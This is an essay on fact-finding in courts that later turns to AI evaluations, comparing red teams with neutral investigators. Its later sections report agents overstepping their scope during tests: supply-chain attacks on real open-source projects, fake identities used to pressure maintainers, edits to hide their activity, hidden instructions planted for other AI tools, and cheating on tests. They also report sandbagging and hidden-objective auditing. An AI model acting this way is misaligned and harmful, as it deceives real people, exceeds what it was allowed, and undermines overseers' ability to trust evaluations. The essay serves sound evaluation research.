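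### The French investigating judge

French criminal procedure gives a judge much more power to search. Suppose the same machine had killed a worker in France. The prosecutor could ask for an investigating judge, and the worker's family could also start an investigation by filing a complaint. The law requires an investigating judge for the most serious crimes, but a fatal accident at work would normally be a lesser offence, for which one is optional. Investigating judges handle only a small share of French criminal cases, and police and prosecutors handle the rest.

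The judge must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The judge can appoint experts and have police search the maker's offices, seize computers and question staff. Police could take the engineer's files even if nobody had mentioned a memo, so this search is the most likely to find the memo if the maker is determined to hide it. A suspect can refuse to answer any questions, which is more protection than a company gets in an EU competition inquiry.

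The suspect and the family can ask for particular steps, such as a second expert opinion. A judge who refuses must give reasons, and the suspect and the family can appeal. The judge can investigate only the events that the prosecutor has referred, and would need a further request to look into an accident with a different machine. At the end, the judge either drops the case or sends it to a trial court, which receives the whole file.

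When one judge leads an investigation, much depends on that judge keeping an open mind. In Outreau, a town in northern France, an investigating judge spent more than a year on what he believed was a large child abuse ring. Seventeen people went on trial in 2004, and the courts eventually acquitted 13 of them, several after years in custody. Parliament voted in 2007 to have three judges lead such investigations, but successive governments postponed the change and then dropped it.

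| | US civil court | German civil court | French investigating judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the search? | Each party's lawyers | The judge, within the facts and evidence the parties put forward | The judge, within the events the prosecutor has referred |
| Who pays? | Each side pays its own lawyers and experts | The loser, as a rule | The state |
| What can the searcher see? | Anything relevant, proportionate and not privileged | Mostly documents that a party has identified | Anything useful to the case, by search and seizure if necessary |
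| Whom can the searcher make answer? | The other party, its staff and outsiders, under oath | Witnesses whom a party has named | Witnesses, though a suspect can stay silent |
| What becomes public? | The trial and most court filings, but not everything exchanged in discovery | The hearings, but not usually the file | The trial, but not the investigation |

### The argument over the German advantage

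In 1985 John Langbein, an American law professor, argued in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* that American judges should take charge of gathering facts. A German judge can stop once one point settles the case, while American lawyers prepare every point in case it comes up at trial. American lawyers also rehearse their witnesses and choose experts based on what they are willing to say. German lawyers mostly avoid contact with witnesses before the hearing, and the court appoints experts who don't work for either side.

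The usual objection to inquisitorial courts is that a judge who directs the search for facts will settle on an answer too early. Langbein replied that German judges have a career incentive to be careful, because senior judges read their work and decide whether to promote them. The parties' lawyers can also point out what a judge has missed. This reply works reasonably well for careless judges, but less well for judges whose superiors share their assumptions.

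Langbein's critics thought he had oversimplified the contrast. Ronald Allen and three colleagues questioned the accuracy of most of his account in 1988, and Langbein wrote a reply. Samuel Gross, another American law professor, was not persuaded that German courts find the truth more often. He also saw some value in inefficient litigation, since a slow and costly process gives people a reason to settle out of court. The question of accuracy remains open because nobody can measure the facts of a lawsuit again, the way the colleges did with factory smoke in Gujarat.

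Mirjan Damaška, a Yale professor who had trained in Yugoslavia, offered a way to explain the differences in *The Faces of Justice and State Authority*, which sorts legal systems by how a state organises its officials and by the purpose its government is meant to serve. Career officials tend to work from a written file that their superiors can check, while lay jurors, who have no superiors, tend to hear witnesses once and decide. A state that uses its courts to carry out policy has a reason to investigate even when the parties would prefer it not to, whereas one that uses them only to settle quarrels can let the parties decide which facts are in dispute.

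German civil courts have career judges and a case file, but the parties define the dispute, so "inquisitorial" describes these courts less well than it describes a French murder investigation. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), which applies Damaška's scheme to the way websites handle complaints, treats the two models as ends of a spectrum and finds no country at either end.

Each country also mixes the two approaches. In a German criminal court, the defence lawyer works for the accused, while the prosecutor must look for evidence both for and against the accused. English civil judges can tell the parties to share one expert, and even an expert hired by one side owes the court a duty that overrides any loyalty to the client. A country can therefore adopt neutral experts without giving up broad discovery, and doing so could address most of Langbein's complaint about American experts.

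### Why one investigator may not search for both sides

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an economic reason, based on how people are paid, why a neutral investigator may not search properly at all, even though it seems obvious that one would search more fairly than two partisans. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out a version of the model that fits the bottling machine quite well.

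Suppose the court orders a full refund if it sees only evidence of a design fault, no refund if it sees only evidence of poor maintenance, and half a refund if it sees both or neither. Each kind of evidence has an independent 80% chance of existing. A search for either kind costs the investigator $1,000 in effort and finds the evidence half the time if it exists, so each search has a 40% chance of success. The court can't tell how hard anyone searched and can pay only according to the final decision.

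Now hire one investigator and pay $5,000 if the case ends in a clear win for either side, with nothing for a half refund.

- With one search, the investigator earns the fee 40% of the time. That is worth $2,000 on average, or $1,000 after costs.
- With two searches, the investigator earns the fee only if exactly one of them succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. That is worth $2,400 on average, or $400 after costs.

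The investigator does better by looking for evidence for one side and then stopping. A search for the other side can turn up evidence that cancels out what the first search found, and the case then looks as it would have if nobody had searched.

The court could raise the fee. Both searches become worthwhile at $12,500, but the court would then pay $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of effort. The higher fee also works only if the investigator has to commit to both searches at the start. Otherwise, an investigator who had already found a design fault would have to spend another $1,000 on a search that could only put the fee at risk. The court could fix this by paying more for a half refund, but an investigator who did nothing would then also collect that larger payment.

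Hiring two advocates avoids this difficulty. The court pays one only if the outcome is a full refund and the other only if it is no refund. Each advocate wins 24% of the time, when their own search succeeds and the other's fails. A fee of about $4,170 per win covers each advocate's costs on average, so the court pays an average of roughly $2,000 for both searches.

The result depends heavily on the restriction on pay. If the court could watch the investigator work, it could pay for two searches. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that reward the information itself and still concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. But the model also assumes that people care only about money and effort. A salaried judge gets the same pay whichever way the case ends, so a second search can't reduce it. The salary doesn't reward the second search either, so the judge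 has to do it out of conscience or because a superior will notice if it's missing.

The model also leaves out two obvious kinds of misconduct by advocates, forging evidence and hiding it. An advocate who found a document that helped the other side would have a strong incentive to hide it.

Beniers and colleagues also found a weakness in the advocates' scheme. Suppose there is time for two rounds of searching, at the same cost each time. In the first round, the buyer's advocate finds a design fault and the maker's advocate finds nothing. The maker's advocate can now win a half refund at best, and gives up because the court pays advocates nothing for that result. To keep both advocates searching, the court has to pay them for a half refund too. With the figures above, it has to pay $3,000 for a half refund and $6,000 for a win, which leaves each advocate with about $1,400 more than the searches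 cost. Having the advocates search one after the other reduces the overpayment, because the court can set the second advocate's fee once it knows what the first has found, but it takes longer.

### When opposed parties reveal the truth

The second argument concerns evidence that the parties already have. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can get the truth from people who only want to win. In their model, a party can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

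Suppose the bottling machine caused a loss of between $0 and $100,000. A naive court believes any proof it sees and guesses $50,000 if it sees none. If the true figure is $70,000 and only the maker knows it, the maker stays silent and the court guesses too low. If the buyer also knows, the buyer proves the $70,000. If the true figure is instead $30,000, the maker proves it. When both know the figure, one of them gains by correcting any wrong guess, so even a naive court reaches the truth.

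A more sceptical court can find the loss using only the maker's evidence, by announcing that it will treat silence as a loss of $100,000. A maker that caused a smaller loss, say $90,000, will then prove it. Only a maker that caused the full $100,000 has nothing to gain by speaking. But the court has to be sure that the maker has the evidence. If the maker might not know the figure, treating silence as guilt will sometimes punish an innocent company.

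The naive court needs a different assumption, namely that the side a piece of evidence would help has that evidence. The buyer would want to show the court the engineer's memo but doesn't know it exists. American discovery partly fixes this by getting the memo to the buyer. Without something similar, opposed interests don't help the court much in finding facts that only one side knows.

Which procedure works better also depends on whether the parties can misstate evidence. Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that the adversarial procedure always does better than the inquisitorial one in a model where parties can withhold evidence but cannot misstate it. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) lets the parties misreport at a cost and finds that the inquisitorial procedure may then do better, even though the parties know the facts perfectly, which ought to favour the adversarial side. A judge can learn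 more from an imperfect inquiry of their own than from two well-informed parties who both distort the facts.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, find that when showing evidence is expensive, each side discloses less because the other is there. The court can then learn less from two parties than it would from one, even when the two want opposite things. For example, suppose a buyer's test results make a design fault 60% likely, and the court will put the chance at 50% if the buyer shows nothing. Showing the results would raise the court's estimate by ten points, which is just worth the cost of preparing them. But if the maker may also have evidence, the buyer expects whatever the maker shows to move the court closer to 60%, perhaps to 54% on average. Showing the results would then gain the buyer only six points, so the buyer withholds them to save the money.

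The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. Each party then reveals more because the other may speak. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In practice, disclosure and concealment both cost money, so a court that wants to benefit from two opposed parties should make disclosure cheap and concealment expensive. American discovery is much better at making concealment expensive than at making disclosure cheap.

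Parties can also mislead a court by presenting only the evidence that most favours them. Suppose five engineers honestly estimate the cost of repairing the machine at $20,000, $30,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $80,000. A neutral judge who heard all five could take the average, $40,000. In an adversarial court, the maker calls the engineer with the lowest estimate and the buyer calls the one with the highest, and a judge who takes the midpoint awards $50,000. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) modelled this contrast between extremes and averages in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*. They found that neither procedure is always better, because the parties' superior information can offset the bias in what they present.

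In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) calculate that the adversarial procedure can deliver a given standard of justice at a lower cost to society. But a defendant's wealth limits how much he or she can investigate, so the standard may be poor and very unequal. Similarly, an injured worker may be unable to afford a good engineer, though a drinks company probably can. In an inquisitorial investigation, the state can decide how much is spent on both sides.

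### Who searches harder in the laboratory

Advocates of the American system had long claimed that partisan lawyers find more facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the claim by having 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in an invented case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had fought in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams down, and Adams stabbed him with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had used more force than he needed to defend himself.

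The students had five chances to buy facts about the fight with points. Each fact cost more than the last, much as the remaining evidence in a real case gets harder to find, and the students thought unspent points would earn them money. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning for one of the two men. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict didn't affect their pay. The researchers also varied what each student believed about the opponent's role, and whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the available facts favoured the student's side.

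Partisans bought more facts than the neutral students only when the facts were going against them, an average of 26 compared with about 20. When half or three-quarters of the facts favoured them, they bought about as many as the neutral students did. A partisan with a bad case had to keep looking for something to use, whereas a neutral student could stop once they felt sure of what had happened.

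The students then chose which facts to send to the judge. Neutral students passed on nearly the same mixture they had found, while partisans left out almost everything that hurt their client. The researchers paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers. The first figure in each cell is the share of facts that favoured one side, and in the mixed pairs this is always the partisan's side.

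| Facts the pair found | Two neutral lawyers | One partisan and one neutral | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | About 50–50 | 60–40 | About 50–50 |
| 25–75 | About 25–75 | About 33–67 | About 36–64 |

When the evidence was balanced, two partisans cancelled each other out. When it was lopsided, they made the weaker side look stronger than it was, because the lawyer with the bad case had searched harder. Mixed pairs, with only one partisan, always helped that partisan's side. When three-quarters of the facts favoured that side, 88% of the facts the judge received would have favoured it. No pairing reliably produced more different facts than the others.

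Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the extra digging by the side that looks weak. The first facts lawyers find may be unrepresentative by chance, and the extra digging would correct for that, while neutral lawyers would pass the error on. But if the first facts were representative, the partisan lawyers misled the judge about a case that really was one-sided. The experiment can't show which happens more often in court, because the researchers fixed the mixture of facts themselves.

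The experiment also tested an unusual kind of search. Students could buy any of the facts, and all of them were true, so nobody could hide a memo or lie about it. They sat in separate cubicles, sometimes with no real opponent, and could not react to each other's evidence. The neutral side was two students acting as lawyers who had been asked to be fair. A German or French court has one judge, who may be more consistent than two students but may also make mistakes that nobody else corrects.

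Thibaut and Walker later published a book about this series of experiments, *Procedural Justice*. Diamond and Zeisel's review, which has the same title, called the book a bold attempt to find out which system serves justice better. The book covers both how people perceive the two procedures and how well the procedures perform. A procedure can do well on one and badly on the other, since people may feel better treated when they have their own lawyer, whether or not the court is more likely to get the facts right.

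### Which procedure uncovers a hidden fact

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues ran an experiment in 2000 that more closely resembled the problem of the engineer's memo. Participants played the parties and the judge in a staged civil dispute in which one side wanted to hide a damaging fact from the court. The parties led the questioning in the adversarial version, and the judge led it in the inquisitorial version. The experimenters also varied whether the other side had no idea of the hidden fact or had a clue that pointed to it.

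The judge's questioning brought out the hidden fact more often when the other side knew nothing, but the adversarial version did better when the other side had a clue. This makes sense for the bottling machine, because a buyer who has heard that another customer's valve failed knows what to press the engineer about and cares more about the answer than a judge does. A buyer who has heard nothing doesn't know what to ask, while a judge can put broad questions to everybody.

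American discovery also lets the buyer ask broad questions. A buyer with no clue to start from can demand every document about the valve and find a clue that way. The judge's advantage in the laboratory might therefore shrink or disappear in an American court, while in Germany the judge might not think to ask about a memo that neither party had raised. The experiment compared who asks the questions, so it can't show how much the rules on documents matter.

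Sometimes the hidden fact never comes out, and the court has to decide anyway. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, treat these cases separately, partly to test Shin's idea that decisions made without the fact would differ predictably between adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. A judge who has heard from two informed opponents can reasonably hold the missing evidence against the one who was more likely to have it. A judge who searched alone learns less from finding nothing, since the search may have been inadequate.

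Both laboratory comparisons gave participants simplified disputes, whereas real parties choose whether to sue and when to give up. Only about one in a hundred American federal civil cases reaches a trial, so a damaging memo would more often raise the settlement amount than sway a jury. Real lawyers and judges also have years of training, and a company may have months to decide how to deal with the memo. Experiments with students who spend an hour or two on a made-up case can show that partisans respond to bad evidence and that a clue changes who asks the best questions, but not how often either kind of court gets a hard case right.

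## Do neutral investigators find what red teams miss?

A red team looks for the inputs most likely to make a model or safeguard fail. A neutral investigator usually also has to find out how often failures happen and under what conditions. It is hard to tell which finds more, because teams with different tasks usually also differ in independence and access.

### Task, independence and access

Investigators differ in their task (the question they have to answer), their independence from the company whose model they examine, and their access (what they can see and use). These can occur in any combination. Anthropic, for example, had a neutral task and excellent access but was investigating itself when it searched its own test records for break-ins like the ones it had disclosed in July 2026. A first scan looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2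 million transcripts the scan had flagged. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as bad.

CAISI, by contrast, was outside the company but did a red team's job. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. If CAISI found flaws that OpenAI's staff had missed, the reason might be its independence, its expertise or simply some extra weeks of work.

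A fair comparison would change only the task. Researchers could plant a dozen known faults in a model, randomly split 40 equally experienced testers into two groups, and give everyone the same access, tools and two weeks. One group would earn a bonus for each distinct failure it produced, and the other for reporting accurately what the model does and how often, even if the findings were unremarkable. The researchers could then compare how many planted faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how far off its estimates were.

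*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gave all investigators the same task and varied their resources, so they can't settle whether neutral investigators find what red teams miss. The experiment on law students varied the task, and partisans searched harder when the facts went against them, but they were buying true facts from a fixed supply. The other evidence comes from real evaluations, which differ in several ways at once.

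### What AISI found by accident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing how well a model can hack. It gave agents running on seven models a security challenge and ran the exercise 122 times. Because this was a test of capability, AISI let the agents use the internet to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer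 to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code.

Agents also sent real people messages and files carrying malicious code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to pick up. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm.

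| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents behave this way. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the rest, so a different mix of models would have changed the overall figure. Some agents also reused what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its task. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

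These problems do little to weaken the evidence that a model can deceive a real person without anyone telling it to, because one example is enough. Some agents did this even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. However, AISI could not tell when the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

General security monitoring caught this behaviour during a test of something else. No red team or neutral investigator had set out to produce or measure it. AISI then had to investigate its own mistakes, including its failure to revisit the decision to allow internet access as models improved. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

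### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI next tested for this behaviour deliberately, in a simulation that touched no live systems. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Astra carried a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

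The reliability of these percentages depends on the number of runs. For example, they would be consistent with 48 runs of each model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference would probably not be due to chance. GPT-5.5's zero would not rule out a low attack rate, because a model that attacks in 6% of runs would make no attacks in 48 runs about one time in 20.

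Unclear instructions explain only part of the result. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Counting violations therefore takes some judgement, because an evaluator who accepted that reply as permission would count fewer.

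AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation. The true rate could be lower than measured if the model attacks more freely because it treats the scenario as harmless, or higher if it behaves better because it treats the scenario as monitored.

AISI's blog files this work under "Red Team", although counting attacks across repeated runs is closer to a neutral investigator's task.

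### What the developers already knew

OpenAI already knew from the Hugging Face attack about the broader problem of agents leaving their assigned scope. It used that incident to design a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol.

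AISI also had an earlier warning from its own study of cheating in its cyber evaluations, published on 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity began. Every model it tested tried to cheat, and AISI noted that others had documented such behaviour before. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI therefore knew that models would break the rules of a test, but it had never seen one try to manipulate real people.

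There are now at least four published figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol goes out of bounds:

| Test | What counted | Share of Sol's runs or cases |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cheating study | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to complete the task | 12.6% |
| AISI's July runs | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% (1 of 35) |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target on a difficult or impossible task | 48% |
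| AISI's September simulation | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% |

All four can be correct. Trying a forbidden shortcut is much easier than completing a supply-chain attack, and an impossible task gives a model more reason to exceed its scope than one it can solve. A figure for a model's propensity therefore means little without a description of the situation in which it was measured.

OpenAI and AISI may have disagreed about Astra because a developer that knows about one failure can train a model to avoid it without removing related failures. But the two organizations also used different tasks and scoring, and outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations using the percentages alone.

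OpenAI did publish the outsiders' results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the launch announcement omitted the independent findings about supply-chain attacks and fake identities, but the system card, a longer document on the model's safety, included them. The card also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That sample was probably much larger than AISI's, but its tasks would seldom have given a model a reason to attack a stranger's software.

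Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also broken into three organisations' systems during the company's cyber evaluations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched its transcripts but did not include AISI's July runs, which it planned to assess separately.

Short tests before use seem particularly likely to miss such behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wider use of its agents inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when it monitored that use. Long tasks on a network were hard to test thoroughly in a short time.

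In these cases, incidents and monitoring revealed more than planned tests of either kind. The comparison is somewhat unfair to red teams, because failures they find and the company fixes before release may never make the news.

### How sampling differs from attack

A neutral investigator who wants to know how often a model misbehaves can run it many times in the same situation and count. Suppose the model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run. The chance that one run looks clean is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

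1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of supply-chain attacks was 6.3%, or about one in every 16 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who ran it 20 times would have about a 27% chance of never seeing one.

| True rate per run | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | In 20 runs | In 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.2% (Astra) | 82% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 9 |
| 6.3% (Sol) | 28% | 73% | 99.9% | 47 |
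| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

Seeing a behaviour once also takes far fewer runs than estimating its rate. An evaluator who sees one attack in 20 runs would estimate a rate of 5%, but the true rate could easily be 1% or 20%.

The formula fails if runs affect one another. In July, one agent's abandoned GitHub accounts made it easier for later agents to misbehave, so 20 such runs would provide less evidence than 20 independent ones. Repeating one prompt 1,000 times doesn't show how the model responds to a different prompt.

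A red team raises the chance that each test produces a failure (*p*) rather than the number of tests (*n*). It starts with the situation it thinks most likely to cause a failure, studies what happened, and then tries something more promising. So it can find failures that would almost never turn up in a sample of ordinary use.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack could let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it worked about half the time. A neutral tester who gave the agent ordinary errands would have been very unlikely to find that combination.

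The one-in-two figure is the chance that the attack works once someone launches it. CAISI's work doesn't show how many attackers would discover it or how often they would use it. A red team can measure the success rate of a particular attack by repeating it, but usually can't convert that into a rate for ordinary use.

A red team's full list of attempts is no better as a sample. Suppose the first 199 prompts fail and the 200th works. The model's failure rate isn't 1 in 200, because the team used what it learned from the earlier prompts to design the last one. That prompt might work every time, and perhaps no customer would ever write it. The AI Security Institute noted in its account of its early evaluations that expert red-teaming takes so much human effort that testers usually try each scenario only once. One trial can show that a failure is possible, but it can hardly distinguish a 10%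 failure rate from a 90% one.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find what was wrong with a model without being told what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned about a set of invented errors, such as graders giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, and then learned to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, so it had apparently adopted the general aim of getting high scores from the grader.

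Four teams who did not know about this objective had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause.

| Teams | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and training data | All three found the hidden objective |
| One team | An interface for sending prompts | Did not find it |

Goyal and colleagues cite the game as a direct test of access. The result fits the idea that deeper access helps, but only four teams took part, and the prompt-only team may have been less skilled or less lucky. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

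The game is more informative about how investigators work. All four teams had a neutral investigator's task, and the successful methods included studying the model's internals, searching its training data and attacking it with awkward prompts. A neutral investigator who refused to provoke the model would lose a good source of evidence.

The game also differed from a normal audit because the researchers had planted a hidden objective for the teams to find. It used only one model, so it couldn't measure how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

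In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game in which it says it evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities. In such games, one side prepares a sandbagging model and the other tries to detect it. Detection matters because an evaluator who reports that a model can't do something is assuming that the model performed as well as it could.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

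Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically than an auditing game can, by replacing human auditors with small neural networks. They trained each network to carry out one audit task and varied three resources: how much of the target model the network could access, how many queries or responses it had to work with, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

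In the first task, the automated auditor estimated how differently a simple model treats two groups of people. It needed many queries and plenty of computing power, but access to the model's internals rarely helped much. The answer is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can already see the outputs mostly needs more of them.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot these substitutions. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries or how much computing power it had. Seeing the model's raw score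 and internal layers helped considerably, probably because substitutions are harder to disguise in them.

The third task was detecting lies by four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The auditor benefited most from seeing the internal layer closest to the output, and deeper layers added little for most models. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and that layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

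Those scores were for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lies. More data often made it slightly worse at recognising them, perhaps because it had learned quirks of the old ones. An evaluator who builds tests from last year's incidents may have the same problem. After its September test, AISI similarly said that past incidents were a valuable guide but that spotting new kinds of failure remained an open question.

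Goyal and colleagues demonstrated these trade-offs for three tasks, two of which used small artificial models, and did not prove a general rule. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. They also did not study access beyond a model's internal layers, so the results don't show how much an auditor would gain from reading a company's messages or questioning its staff.

The results are evidence against a rule giving every auditor the same access. If an auditor is studying a model's average behaviour, a company might reasonably offer more queries instead of access to the model's internals. But more queries would not help at all if the auditor sees only yes-or-no predictions and needs to know whether the company has substituted the answers.

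### Finding out what a model can do

An investigator who tries hard to make the model succeed has a clear advantage in testing what it can do. One genuine success shows that the model can do a task, while a failure may only mean that the tester chose poor tools or stopped too soon.

AISI showed this in December 2026 with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. It had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released that year would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI said the results were a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

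The time allowed made a big difference. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An evaluator who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. Irregular, another outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model left most of Irregular's medium and hard hacking challenges unsolved and solved none at the highest level. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the targets were different and more effort might have solved some of Irregular's challenges.

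Someone still has to check how much the test conditions contributed to a success. A mistake in the network's router let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they could skip a stage AISI had meant them to complete. The network also had no human defenders, and one Windows protection was off. AISI disclosed all this itself. A red team that only had to break in would have less reason to look for such problems, and a company whose product had just failed would be tempted to exaggerate them. A neutral reviewer could rerun the test with the router fixed and see whether the models still succeeded.

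### Finding out what a model tends to do

Propensity depends on how often an agent does something, so a neutral investigator, who samples typical tasks, has the better method for measuring it. But sampling works badly when dangerous situations are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks seem impossible, and it attacks outside software in 30% of those and never otherwise. Its overall attack rate is 0.3%, so a neutral tester who runs 100 typical tasks has only about a 26% chance of seeing an attack. A red team that thinks of trying impossible tasks will probably see one within ten runs, but may leave readers with the impression that the agent attacks outside software in almost a third of all its tasks.

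The red team identifies a dangerous situation, and the neutral team measures how often it arises in real use and how often the model then misbehaves. If 0.3% of a million weekly tasks led to attacks, there would be 3,000 attacks a week. That estimate is more useful for deciding on safeguards than one either team could produce alone. The neutral team should also keep sampling situations that the red team considered safe, in case the red team was wrong.

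Cost limits how many runs evaluators can sample. If each run cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the 299 runs needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-100 behaviour would cost about $128,000. For a one-in-1,000 behaviour, the cost would be about $1.3 million. Evaluators will therefore need attacks and continuous monitoring to look for rare behaviour that could do great harm, even if they never get a reliable estimate of how often it occurs. Neither method fully solves the problem of a model that behaves differently when a situation looks like a test.

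Independence matters more when a company reports finding no failures than when it reports finding one. If a company's red team demonstrates a failure and publishes the steps, an outsider with access to the model can repeat them. A company's claim that its model misbehaves in 0% of cases is much harder to check, because it depends on which cases the company chose. Independent evaluators are scarce, so they could do the most good by repeating the tests in which the company found nothing, using cases they choose themselves. The company's red team would still be useful, provided it has to hand over the failures it finds.
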